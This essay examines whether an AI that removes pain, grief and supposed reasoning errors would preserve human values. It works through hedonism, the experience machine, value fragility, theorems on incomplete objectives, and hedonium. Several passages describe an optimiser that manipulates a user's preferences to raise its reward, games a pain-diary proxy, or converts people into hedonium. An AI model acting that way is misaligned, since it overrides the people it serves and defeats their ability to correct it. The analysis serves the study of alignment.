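# Would an AI that removed pain, unwanted emotions and irrationality preserve human values?

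## What it would mean to preserve human values

An AI trying to make people happier could change their circumstances, by finding them work, company or a cure. It could also change the people themselves, so that their existing circumstances trouble them less. Changing people raises an old problem in moral philosophy, about what makes a life go well, and a newer one in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. If an AI removed pain, unwelcome emotions and mistakes of reasoning, people would presumably feel better, but it is harder to say whether they would still have what they had valued.

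In an invented case, Mara has had back pain for eleven years and still grieves for her sister, who died two winters ago. She also runs the bookshop their grandfather opened and keeps it going out of loyalty to the family, though it loses money every year. A well-meaning AI offers to end the pain, end the grief, and correct her attachment to the shop. It attributes that attachment to the sunk-cost error, which is continuing with something because of money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. If each change worked as described, Mara would sleep soundly, think of her sister without distress, and sell the shop.

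Hardly anyone would tell Mara to refuse the first offer. The other two make people more uneasy, for reasons that depend on what they think she would lose.

### Final and instrumental value

Mara's painkillers have only instrumental value, meaning they matter for what they bring about. If the pain went away, she could throw them out and lose nothing. *A Distinction in Value*, by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, defines final value as the value something has as an end, for its own sake. The paper separates this from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. The bookshop suggests why someone might draw that distinction. Mara may value the shop for its own sake because of whose shop it was. Another shop with the same shelves and better sales would not replace it, but an AI that examined only the stock and the accounts would find no reason to keep the shop.

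So preserving a person's values means keeping what has final value for her, not everything she now uses or does. Mara may be unsure what has final value for her. A month after selling, she might find that she had only ever wanted the company of the regular customers, and that a reading group did just as well.

What Mara values can also differ from what is good for her. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) defines wellbeing as what is non-instrumentally good for someone, which excludes things that are good only in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a gift to charity can be morally good while it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the giver. Similarly, Mara's loyalty might make her own life worse and still be something she would hate to lose. An AI could therefore raise her wellbeing while destroying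 one of her values. This would be impossible only on a theory that ties wellbeing closely to what people value.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort such theories into three families, following Derek Parfit (1984). Hedonism is the view that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. For a hedonist, friendship or a university degree is good for a person only because it adds to her pleasure or reduces her pain (Gabriel, Manzini et al., *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024). On this view, Mara should accept all three offers if doing so would make her feel better over the rest of her life.

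A careful hedonist might hesitate at that proviso, because people who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it. Those who believe that reading or friendship matters in its own right probably enjoy it more. If the AI removed Mara's attachments, it might leave her with less to enjoy. But this is a practical worry, and a sufficiently capable AI could remove the hedonist's objection by supplying the enjoyment some other way.

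Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Mara wants the pain gone, so the theory clearly supports the first offer. She wants her grief to stop keeping her awake, but she doesn't want to stop missing her sister. She also wants to keep the shop, and the AI proposes to remove that desire. Desire theorists have to say which desires count. If only present desires count, the sale doesn't make Mara's life worse, because after the correction she no longer wants the shop and none of her desires goes unfulfilled.

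Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime does not help, as an example from Parfit shows. A drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes each morning with a strong craving for it and suffers if the craving is not met. The drug is free and never runs out. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so the total rises every day, yet there seems to be no reason to start. An AI that could create desires and then satisfy them would be like the drug's supplier. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which would protect the shop if Mara sees herself as the person who keeps it. Others appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if fully informed and reasoning without error. The AI's third offer relies on something like this, since it is based on the assumption that a clear-headed Mara would sell.

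Objective list theory is the view that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. What a theorist advises Mara depends on the list. Most would include freedom from pain. A theorist who lists deep relationships might ask whether grief is part of Mara's relationship with her sister or only damage left by its end. In the case of the shop, the list could give reasons on both sides. Loyalty could be on it, but so could knowledge, and if Mara is making a mistake about sunk costs, correcting it would be good for her. Gabriel and colleagues also ask who gets to write the list, and whether its author may overrule someone who disagrees.

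One compromise is to say that the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. This answers the charge of élitism, but it implies that once the AI has removed Mara's attachment to the shop, the shop no longer does her any good. The AI's removal of her attachment would then be justified by its own effect.

The theories roughly agree about the back pain. They disagree about changes to what Mara cares about, and we can't judge those changes by how she feels afterwards unless we assume that hedonism is true.

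### Four tests of preservation

Suppose Mara accepts all three offers, and a year later a friend wants to know whether her values have been preserved. The friend could check whether the things Mara valued still exist, whether Mara still cares about them, whether she agreed to the changes beforehand, and whether she agrees with them now.

Either the shop or Mara's attachment to it can survive without the other. The AI might buy the shop and run it at a loss forever, though Mara no longer cares about it, or the shop might burn down and Mara mourn it. People also sell their shops and outgrow old loyalties in ordinary life, and nobody need have wronged them. Value loss is narrower. It occurs when a change meant to benefit people removes something they valued or their capacity to value it.

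Mara's agreement beforehand matters because it is her life. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) takes it as common ground that an intervention's permissibility sometimes depends on the person's prior consent. But people can also consent out of wishful thinking. Mara might agree to end her grief because she pictures a night's sleep, without picturing her sister's birthday going by unnoticed. A person's earlier judgment is also not always wiser than their later judgment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants at the outset and keeps acting on it. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

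A person's agreement afterwards is the easiest evidence to collect that her values were preserved, but the weakest taken alone, because whoever changes her mind can also change what she thinks of the change. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) imagines a drug that would warp a person's perceptions so that she made terrible, harmful choices but felt happy with them and was glad to have taken it. Knowing in advance that she would be glad gives her no reason to take the drug.

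Harman's main argument is that even reasonable gladness about a choice afterwards does not show that the choice was the better one. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is considering having a child now. If she does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists, without being confused or misinformed, but it would still have been better to wait. Harman therefore rejects the principle that, roughly, if a person can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something, and that she will be no worse placed to judge it then, she should prefer it now. Harman allows that the corresponding principle for beliefs may well be sound, since beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change. Reasonable preferences can change because they depend partly on whom a person loves.

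If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one too. Mara is in much the same position. She will be glad to be rid of the shop once it is sold, but if she had refused to sell, she might well have been glad to have kept it. Since she could end up approving of either choice, her later approval gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

Chwang's defence of after-the-fact consent limits how far this scepticism can go. When an officer drags a stranger back from an unsafe bridge with no time to explain, as in John Stuart Mill's example, the stranger's later consent seems to carry real weight. Brainwashing can corrupt consent given in advance just as thoroughly as consent given later, so Chwang locates the problem in how the consent was caused. The man at the bridge decides using his own reason, which brainwashing would have bypassed. Chwang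 doesn't settle which causes are acceptable, and that is most of the problem for an AI that alters minds. Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Consent here means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, so Mara could be glad to be free of the grief and still hold that the AI had no right to take it away.

If Chwang is right about causal routes, Mara's later approval should count for more with some offers than with others. After her back pain ended, she could still largely judge the result by the standards she had before. Correcting her attachment to the shop would change one of those standards, and her approval of the sale would then be one of the treatment's effects.

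### Objectives and proxies

In the standard mathematical model of optimising an objective, an AI receives a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), when its action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′. The optimal policy, or rule for acting, maximises the expected sum of these rewards over some period. People are part of the world in this model, so the AI's actions can change what they tend to want, and changing it can increase the total reward.

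Carroll and colleagues use a deliberately crude example to show how a system can score well by changing what a person values. The system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each later one at +100. If the system scores every step by Bob's opinion at that step, the total after *n* exposures is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which turns positive at the third. Over any period of three steps or more, the optimal policy is therefore to convert him, even if the system has no malice and makes no arithmetic mistake.

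If Mara were in Bob's place, an AI that scored itself on her daily contentment could accept one miserable week, while it weakened her attachment to the shop, in exchange for decades of higher scores. Whoever sets the AI's objective has to decide whether it should serve Mara as she was before the change, as she is after it, or as she is at any given time. An AI that maximised only pleasure would favour hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, over any version of Mara.

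But nobody can measure contentment directly, so in practice an AI works with a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a rating or a smile. Gabriel and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to measure and how closely it follows the real thing, which researchers call its construct validity. Income is easy to measure but a poor guide to how satisfied people are with their lives. Even health can be a weak proxy. In one study they cite, of people towards the end of life, illness accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in reported wellbeing.

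A proxy can fail Mara in two ways. First, it may leave out something that matters. The U-index, which psychologists use to estimate how much time people spend in an unpleasant state, would probably improve with each of the three offers, but it doesn't measure the value of a bookshop. Second, a proxy may become less accurate once an AI works to improve it. Mara's pain diary is a fair record of her pain as long as nobody is trying to bring the numbers down. An AI trying to lower them could treat her back, or it could make her less inclined to complain.

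### The question and the evidence

Suppose an AI removes someone's pain, unwanted emotions and errors of reasoning. To judge whether it has preserved her values, we can ask whether the things that had final value for her still exist and whether she still cares about them. We can also ask whether she agreed beforehand, knowing what she would lose, and whether she agrees afterwards through a process that left her judgement her own. The answers may differ for each of the three removals, and may also depend on whether the AI aims at her good or at a proxy for it.

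Argument can establish what follows from a theory of wellbeing and whether someone's views are consistent, but it starts from judgements about cases such as Mara's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, hedonism and desire theory rest on reflective judgement as much as objective lists do, and that judgement can be mistaken. Surveys and experiments can show how widely people share a judgement and whether it changes with the wording, though a majority may be wrong about what is good for it. Clinical cases bear most directly on whether caring survives, because some people have lost the ability to feel pain or emotion. However, they lost it through illness, injury or inheritance, and seldom lost that alone, so their cases are only loosely comparable to what a precise and well-meant AI would do. Studies of AI systems can test whether a system trained to please its users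 acts to change their opinions, as the arithmetic of Bob's case predicts, but they cannot settle whether Mara, content and without her shop, has lost anything that matters.

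## Arguments that happiness leaves out other things people value

If Mara accepts all three of the AI's offers, she will feel better, but her friends may still think she has lost something. Hedonists have to say that her friends are wrong. Philosophers have attacked hedonism on this point for fifty years, mostly with thought experiments about imaginary machines. Writers on AI have since used the same intuition to warn that an AI whose objective leaves out one thing people value might destroy nearly everything of value.

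### Why someone might think that only feelings matter

Hedonism gets much of its appeal from cases like one in Gregory's *Hedonism* (2015). A man's brother has moved to Australia, and the two cannot contact each other. In a single day the brother enjoys a party, breaks his arm, gets relief from the pain, hears that he is dying of cancer, and then hears that doctors can treat it. Theories that count family ties or satisfied desires as good for people imply that the man at home may have gained and lost throughout the day without noticing, which many people find incredible.

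This reaction rests on the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it changes what her experiences are like. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) defends the requirement with an argument about death. If fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could benefit her after she died. But Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson despaired of ever finding an audience, and their great fame after death does not make their lives less unfortunate. So nothing benefits the dead, and the natural explanation is that they have no experiences.

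The requirement rules out even the compromise view that friendship benefits a person only if she enjoys it. Suppose her friend secretly stops caring about her, but she goes on enjoying the friendship. The compromise view implies that she has been harmed, even though her experience hasn't changed. An opponent of hedonism will probably accept that she has been harmed and reject the requirement. Gregory suspects that the requirement is so close to hedonism that arguing from it may persuade only people who already accept hedonism.

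In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality found in conscious experience. The scientist writes down colours, sounds and smells, and then two qualities she can describe only as "good" and "bad". If Rawlette is right, we observe the goodness of pleasure by feeling it, and don't have to infer it from anything else.

Philosophers since G. E. Moore have objected that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because "Is pleasure good?" is a sensible question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" is not. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. On this view, a torturer's pleasure is good purely as a feeling, although the disposition that produces it is terrible, and nobody could coherently hold that pleasant feelings in themselves are bad in every way.

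This argument strongly supports the claim that pleasure is good, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nothing else is, because feeling pleasure can't show anyone that knowledge or loyalty is worthless. Rawlette responds by defining "intrinsically good" as having that positive quality of experience. This definition implies that people who think friendship is good in itself have misunderstood the term, and it is hard to believe that so many careful opponents of hedonism have made only that mistake.

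### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience she likes while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and comes out for ten minutes or ten hours between choices. Inside, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay out for their sake.

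The passage is only four paragraphs long, and Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, compares it to a Rorschach test because readers find such different arguments in it. Nozick's restatement of 1989 supports this version:

1. If hedonism is true, nothing affects how well a life goes for someone except how it feels from the inside.
2. A life in the machine could feel at least as good from the inside as any life outside it.
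3. So if hedonism is true, no life would be better for a person than a life in the machine.
4. Some lives outside the machine would be better for a person.
5. So hedonism is false.

Nozick gives three reasons for the fourth premise. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Finally, the tank limits us to a reality that people have made, so we can't have contact with anything deeper.

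Two other machines in the passage get less attention than the tank but resemble a helpful AI more closely. A transformation machine turns a person into any sort of person she wants to be, so long as she remains herself. Nozick thinks nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank, and he concludes that something besides experience and character must matter. A result machine produces in the world any result she would have produced herself, so it satisfies any wish to make a difference. Nozick finds all these machines disturbing mainly because of "their living of our lives for us".

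An AI that corrected Mara's reasoning would be a kind of transformation machine, and one that ran the bookshop for her would be a kind of result machine. Neither would deceive her. If they still leave something out, it must be her own part in what happens, and Nozick says little about why that should matter. People let machines produce many results for them, such as clean dishes, without regret. The intuition that a person's own part matters seems to apply only to activities that the person already regards as theirs.

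In the 1989 text, Nozick also gives an example that involves no technology. He says we would not wish our children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never detected, with admirers who mocked them in private and a partner who had secret affairs. He adds that we do not care only about total happiness, since most of us would prefer a life that grows happier to one that grows less happy, even if the second contained slightly more happiness overall.

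### The discovery pill

The futurist Greg Stock once argued in a talk that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery with a simulation of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls agreeing and seeing this as a reason to make sure he never took one.

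The pill isolates the issue better than the tank does, because someone who takes it keeps her family, her home and control of her life, and lacks only the discovery. One reader of the essay doubted that the pill would work, since she would look for the accomplishment behind her joy and find none. A better pill could add a false memory of the accomplishment, but it would then be a small experience machine.

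Yudkowsky still thinks feelings matter. In his view, a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures nobody ever sees has no value, and a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and somebody takes joy in it.

Another reader replied that Yudkowsky must value discovery because valuing it makes him happy. The essay contains an answer. A blogger with a headache may take ibuprofen mainly to finish a post, even though the pill also relieves the pain. Likewise, everything we choose could make us happy without happiness being our only reason for choosing it.

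### What hedonists can say in reply

Hedonists can explain why people would refuse the machine even if pleasure were the only thing good for them. Pleasure tends to elude those who pursue it directly, as John Stuart Mill learned during a depression: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." A hedonist should therefore expect sensible people to want real friends for their own sake. Their refusal to enter the machine would be a useful habit applied to a case where it no longer brings them more pleasure.

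Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, argues that this reply counts against the hedonists who use it. Joseph Butler suggested in 1726 that pleasure comes from satisfying desires for things other than pleasure. If so, rational people who came to believe that only pleasure is worth wanting would stop wanting those other things and lose most of their pleasure. Dietz thinks that a theory of value should, other things equal, work for the rational people who accept it. Hedonists can answer that a theory may be true even if it is a bad one to believe.

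If Butler is right, an AI that removed people's attachments could not supply the lost enjoyment some other way. Altruism would not help, because people who wanted only one another's pleasure would have no other desires whose satisfaction could give them pleasure. But Bramble and Rawlette hold that pleasure is a way of feeling, regardless of what the person wants. If they are right, the AI could produce it directly.

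Evolution offers another explanation for why people refuse the machine. Ancestors who were content with feeling fed or loved would have left fewer descendants than those who insisted on actual food and partners. We would then dislike the machine whether or not contact with reality is good for us. However, natural selection also explains why we seek pleasure and avoid pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits our dislike of the machine, it also threatens our attitudes to pleasure and pain, unless the hedonist has independent evidence that pleasure is good. Rawlette's appeal to direct acquaintance would provide such evidence, so the evolutionary reply depends on whether that argument succeeds.

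A third reply is that people do want real things, but getting what they want is not therefore good for them. Mara's loyalty to the shop, for example, may do her no good. In 1974 Nozick moved quickly from the claim that we would not use the machine to the claim that something besides experience matters to us. By 1989 he held instead that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. This blocks the reply, but it comes close to asserting the fourth premise without arguing for it.

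Gregory strengthens the case against hedonism by comparing two equally and wonderfully pleasant lives, one inside the machine and one outside. A hedonist has to call them equally good, which is harder to accept than the claim that a blissful life inside the machine is better than a mediocre one outside it. Gregory also mentions Freud, who supposedly refused painkillers for his jaw cancer because they would cloud his thinking. If that was prudent, achievement seems to matter apart from pleasure. The hedonist can reply that Freud took pleasure in knowing he could still work, and that refusing the painkillers would have been foolish if he hadn't.

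Bramble defends hedonism by questioning the second premise, arguing that the machine might be unable to supply the pleasures of love over many years. On this view, only people who really love us get the small things right, such as when to be patient or when to make a joke. The defence would not work against a machine that could fake this behaviour without feeling love.

Hedonists' best defence is probably to distinguish between wanting something and benefiting from it. But hedonists who make this defence accept that people value things other than pleasure, so it doesn't show that an AI that secured only people's pleasure would preserve their values.

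### Why losing one value might mean losing nearly all

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) considers futures controlled by minds that lack one part of human values. A mind with nearly all of human morality but no boredom, meaning no desire to avoid repeating the same thing, might find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might have all the right feelings without caring whether they were about anything real, and so feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky writes, though he adds that only some blows would do this.

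Boredom is a difficult case for an AI that removes unwanted emotions, because hardly anyone would ask to keep it, yet removing it could also remove the desire for novelty. Yudkowsky's example concerns a mind that steers the future, which is different from relieving one person's boredom. But an AI that treated every complaint of boredom as a request to remove the emotion might end up removing that desire from everyone.

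Yudkowsky thinks even a highly intelligent AI might not notice that removing the desire for novelty was a mistake, because human boredom is a product of our particular evolution and intelligence doesn't require it. An AI with a fixed objective would explore only while exploring helped it meet that objective, and then repeat the best option it had found. Once the desire for novelty was gone, no one would want to restore it.

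Some hedonists would object to the endless replay too, although those who simply add up pleasure would see no loss. Bramble argues that purely repeated pleasures do not in themselves make a life go better, though they may refresh us for new ones.

*Value is Fragile* mostly states a conclusion, and Yudkowsky refers readers to years of earlier posts for the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs that argument in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In his reconstruction, two objectives may agree across the ordinary options people face, but they diverge in the far larger space that an extreme optimiser searches. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong objective may then be no better than a random one, judged by the right objective. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that the errors in Yudkowsky's examples are fairly special,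 because each removes something entirely, such as novelty or consciousness.

### How far one value can replace another

An example shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness, *H*, and knowledge, *K*. The table gives the value of three ways to divide them, under three assumptions about how happiness and knowledge combine.

| Happiness / knowledge | √(*H* × *K*) | (√*H* + √*K*)² / 2 | *H* + *K* |
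|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 / 10 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The fragility argument depends on how far values can replace one another. If true value is the square root of *H* times *K*, an AI that maximizes only happiness will spend all 100 units on it and produce nothing of value. If true value is *H* plus *K*, the same AI does no harm, since each unit of happiness makes up for a lost unit of knowledge. In the middle column, the two can partly replace each other, and the AI loses half the value.

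It also matters whether the AI omits knowledge or merely gives it too little weight. Under the square-root assumption, an AI that maximised *H*^0.9 × *K*^0.1 would choose the 90/10 split and still achieve 30 of a possible 50, even though its weights were badly wrong. At least in this small case, Grace seems right that leaving a value out is far worse than misjudging its importance.

Small errors can still add up when there are many values. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, which summarises work from the research group Forethought, represents the value of a future as the product of many factors. With ten factors, a society that achieved 90 per cent on each would reach only about 35 per cent of the possible value.

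Yudkowsky's remarks about the pill and the screensaver suggest multiplication, since a discovery without joy and joy without a discovery both fall short. But as Gregory observes, false pleasures surely count for something. A pleasant illusion is better than no pleasure, and much better than a painful illusion. This fits the middle column better than the first. On that view, a future of contented people who knew nothing would still have some value, though it would be a great loss.

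Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a future filled with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Whether that future would be a loss depends on which theory of value is right, and we can't find that out by calculating how much value each future contains. On an objective list theory, the happiness machines' future might lack almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of rich human lives might instead be a terrible waste, because the same resources could have supported more bliss.

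### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives that leave things out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and her utility rises whenever any of them increases. Limited resources restrict which combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and maximizes it.

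If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

This needn't be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. It assumes that for every level of utility *u*, however low, the set of possible states at least that good for the person is compact. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than *u*. Then, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising the incomplete objective must eventually push her utility down to *u* or below. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least some incomplete objectives.

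The *H* + *K* case with a fixed budget of 100 fails the condition. If knowledge could fall without limit, the robot could trade 900 units of it for 900 of happiness, and the total would not change. But a sum of values can still fall when the limit takes a different form. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends online content, and utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing. The limit applies to the sum of their squares, so each extra unit of one attribute uses up more of the limit than the last. When the system optimises any two of the four, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

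The same thing happens with happiness and knowledge. If *H*² + *K*² cannot exceed 5,000, an even split gives a total of 50 + 50 = 100, while happiness alone reaches only about 71. So the harm from an incomplete objective depends on what it takes to produce each valued thing as well as on how people weigh them.

The theorem assumes an objective that never changes and a robot that never stops optimising. Reviewers questioned how far the theorem applies to current real-world settings (NeurIPS meta-review, 2020). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better if the robot leaves alone attributes the objective doesn't mention or, under some further assumptions, if she can keep revising the objective.

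A designer might hope to avoid the problem by describing human values more fully. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate the minimum information this would take for a highly capable AI with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. The minimum is *D* / *p* bits, where *p* is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, and *D* is the gap between a safe level of value and the level an expert optimiser would reach with an arbitrary goal.

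The number of bits required depends heavily on the inputs. If the safe level is 0.5, the arbitrary-goal level is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, less than many photographs take up. The requirement becomes prohibitive if arbitrary goals yield vastly less value than 0.01, or if particular outcomes are far harder to bring about. Marklund and colleagues think this is realistic. For an AI that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

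Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the AI can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, because someone who knows why Mara loves her shop could make a fair guess about how she would feel about losing her grandfather's house. They extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value, and leave other forms of generalisation for later work. They also prove that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount can make even a crude objective useful.

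### Whether other people's values would pass

Carlsmith points out that the general argument for the fragility of value isn't specific to machines. If extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong objective leads to a worthless future, it should do so even when the objective is another human's. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, a future optimised for their values would be about as worthless as one in which an AI turned everything into paperclips, Yudkowsky's stock example of a worthless goal.

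Even very similar people can disagree badly when their values are taken to extremes. Utilitarians who want the most pleasure and those who want the least suffering share many habits of thought and often read the same blogs. Carlsmith suggests that with unlimited power, the first group would aim for a universe of bliss and the second for an empty one.

Carlsmith describes the reply that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough as a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without that hypothesis, the argument tends towards absurdity. A person could trust only her present self with the future, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values by tomorrow.

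Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and expects that many people would produce something far better than paperclips. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason for hope even if few possible futures are good. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Aiming at a good future could work the same way, but only if whoever is in charge aims at roughly the right thing. If we would trust a decent stranger to do that even though their values differ from ours, then not every small difference in values would ruin the future, and an AI's values might not have to match ours exactly either.

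## Hedonium, or matter arranged for the most pleasure

Total hedonistic utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, whoever or whatever feels it. If they gave an AI that goal, it would at first relieve Mara's back pain and grief, because both lower the sum. But it would have no reason to stop once she felt better, or even to keep her alive. The greatest sum probably requires turning everything, including people, into hedonium.

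### From the sum to hedonium

Say that the AI has a fixed stock of resources, *R*, and several ways of using it. If it puts *r*₁ units into a use that yields *h*₁ of net pleasure per unit, *r*₂ into a use that yields *h*₂, and so on, the value of the outcome is

*V* = *r*₁*h*₁ + *r*₂*h*₂ + …, where *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … = *R*.

Moving one unit of resources from a use that yields 3 to a use that yields 5 raises *V* by 2, however much the second use already receives. The AI should therefore keep moving resources until everything goes to the use with the highest yield. The formula gives no extra value to variety or to things that already exist.

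Human brains are very unlikely to produce the most pleasure for the energy they use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, needs a body that uses several times as much, and devotes most of its activity to functions such as vision and balance. Natural selection also made pleasure fade, since an animal that stayed blissful after one meal would not have gone looking for the next. Suppose Mara, after her treatments, feels 10 units of pleasure an hour in a body that uses 100 watts. If a device could feel as much on 10 watts, Mara's 100 watts could run ten devices, which would feel a total of 100 units an hour.

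In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defines hedonium as the matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Measuring pleasure per unit of energy instead might favour a different design, but it is hard to think of a measure by which the human body would be the best one.

The derivation assumes that pleasures add up, so that a million copies of one blissful moment count for a million times as much as one. Someone who agrees with Bramble that pure repetition adds nothing would want a variety of pleasures instead. The derivation also assumes that something much simpler than a person can feel pleasure. If only living tissue can, hedonium would have to be living tissue, but it still wouldn't need limbs or a personal identity.

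An AI that arranges matter for the most pleasure may even have to eliminate companionship. Suppose that running a mind takes 1 unit of resources and giving it a working model of another mind takes 0.1. Ten solitary minds then take 10 units. If each of the ten knows the other nine, the AI also has to run 90 models, and the total is 10 + 90 × 0.1 = 19 units. The same 19 units could run 19 solitary minds, so companionship has to make each of the ten 1.9 times as happy as a solitary mind to produce as much pleasure. Among a hundred minds who all know one another, it has to make each of them 10.9 times as happy.

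A mind that knows two others takes only 1.2 units, and many people would say that two good friends make them more than a fifth happier. But friends make people happier because of how human brains happen to work. Someone designing a mind from scratch might be able to maximize its pleasure without giving it any friends, and friendship would then use resources without adding any pleasure. Memory, plans and change would also survive only if they turned out to be necessary for pleasure.

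### Who would build it, and the reserved galaxy

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, gave the name "utilitronium shockwave" to a process that would spread outwards and convert all the matter it reached into bliss. Pearce presents this as an implication of classical utilitarianism, but for actual people he favours a life of varying degrees of happiness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then brought hedonium into the debate about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people.

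An AI wouldn't start making hedonium merely because it understood utilitarianism. Häggström discusses an AI whose only goal is to win at Go. It could work out that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure and still have no reason to care. The discovery would change its goal only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold.

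If it did hold, and hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality, a superintelligent AI would turn us into hedonium regardless of what its designers had intended. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but knowing this did not compel an AI to act on it, the designers could choose the AI's values. Häggström thinks they would then face a momentous dilemma, because what is best for humanity would differ from what is best for the universe.

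As a compromise, Bostrom suggests giving hedonium almost the whole accessible universe and keeping a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where the civilisations of humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. Since this would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, the preserve would take up roughly 0.000000001 per cent of the total. Cosmic expansion may put many of those galaxies out of reach, but if spacecraft could get to only four billion, the preserve would still take up just 0.000000025 per cent.

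A strict utilitarian cares about how much pleasure is lost, even if it is a tiny percentage of the total. A galaxy of hedonium might contain vastly more pleasure than all human lives so far. Giving it up for humans, who would produce less pleasure with the same resources, would be a terrible mistake by utilitarian standards. The compromise makes more sense as an agreement made in advance. Suppose utilitarians have a chance *p* of getting everything if they refuse to share, and a chance *q* of getting all but one galaxy if they agree to share. With a hundred billion galaxies at stake, they gain from sharing whenever *q* × (1 − 10⁻¹¹) is greater than *p*, so almost any improvement in their chances is worth giving up a galaxy.

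Carl Shulman, a researcher who is sympathetic to this style of reasoning but rejects the label "utilitarian", made a similar point in the discussion of richard_ngo's (2019) *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* He called it "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" not to leave existing beings even one galaxy, and thought even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit to leaving one.

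A bargain requires both sides to have something to offer, though. Once one side controls the AI, that side no longer needs the other's agreement, and its earlier promises are reliable only if something still makes it keep them.

### Pleasure without lives

People who find a utilitarian future attractive usually imagine lives in it. Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many worthwhile lives would never be lived if space colonisation were delayed. Counting lives works well enough today, because only creatures with lives are known to feel pleasure. An engineer who could produce pleasure separately would not need to produce the life around it. The most efficient design might endlessly repeat a single moment, such as Mara's pleasure when a regular customer comes in out of the rain, without recreating the shop or the customer.

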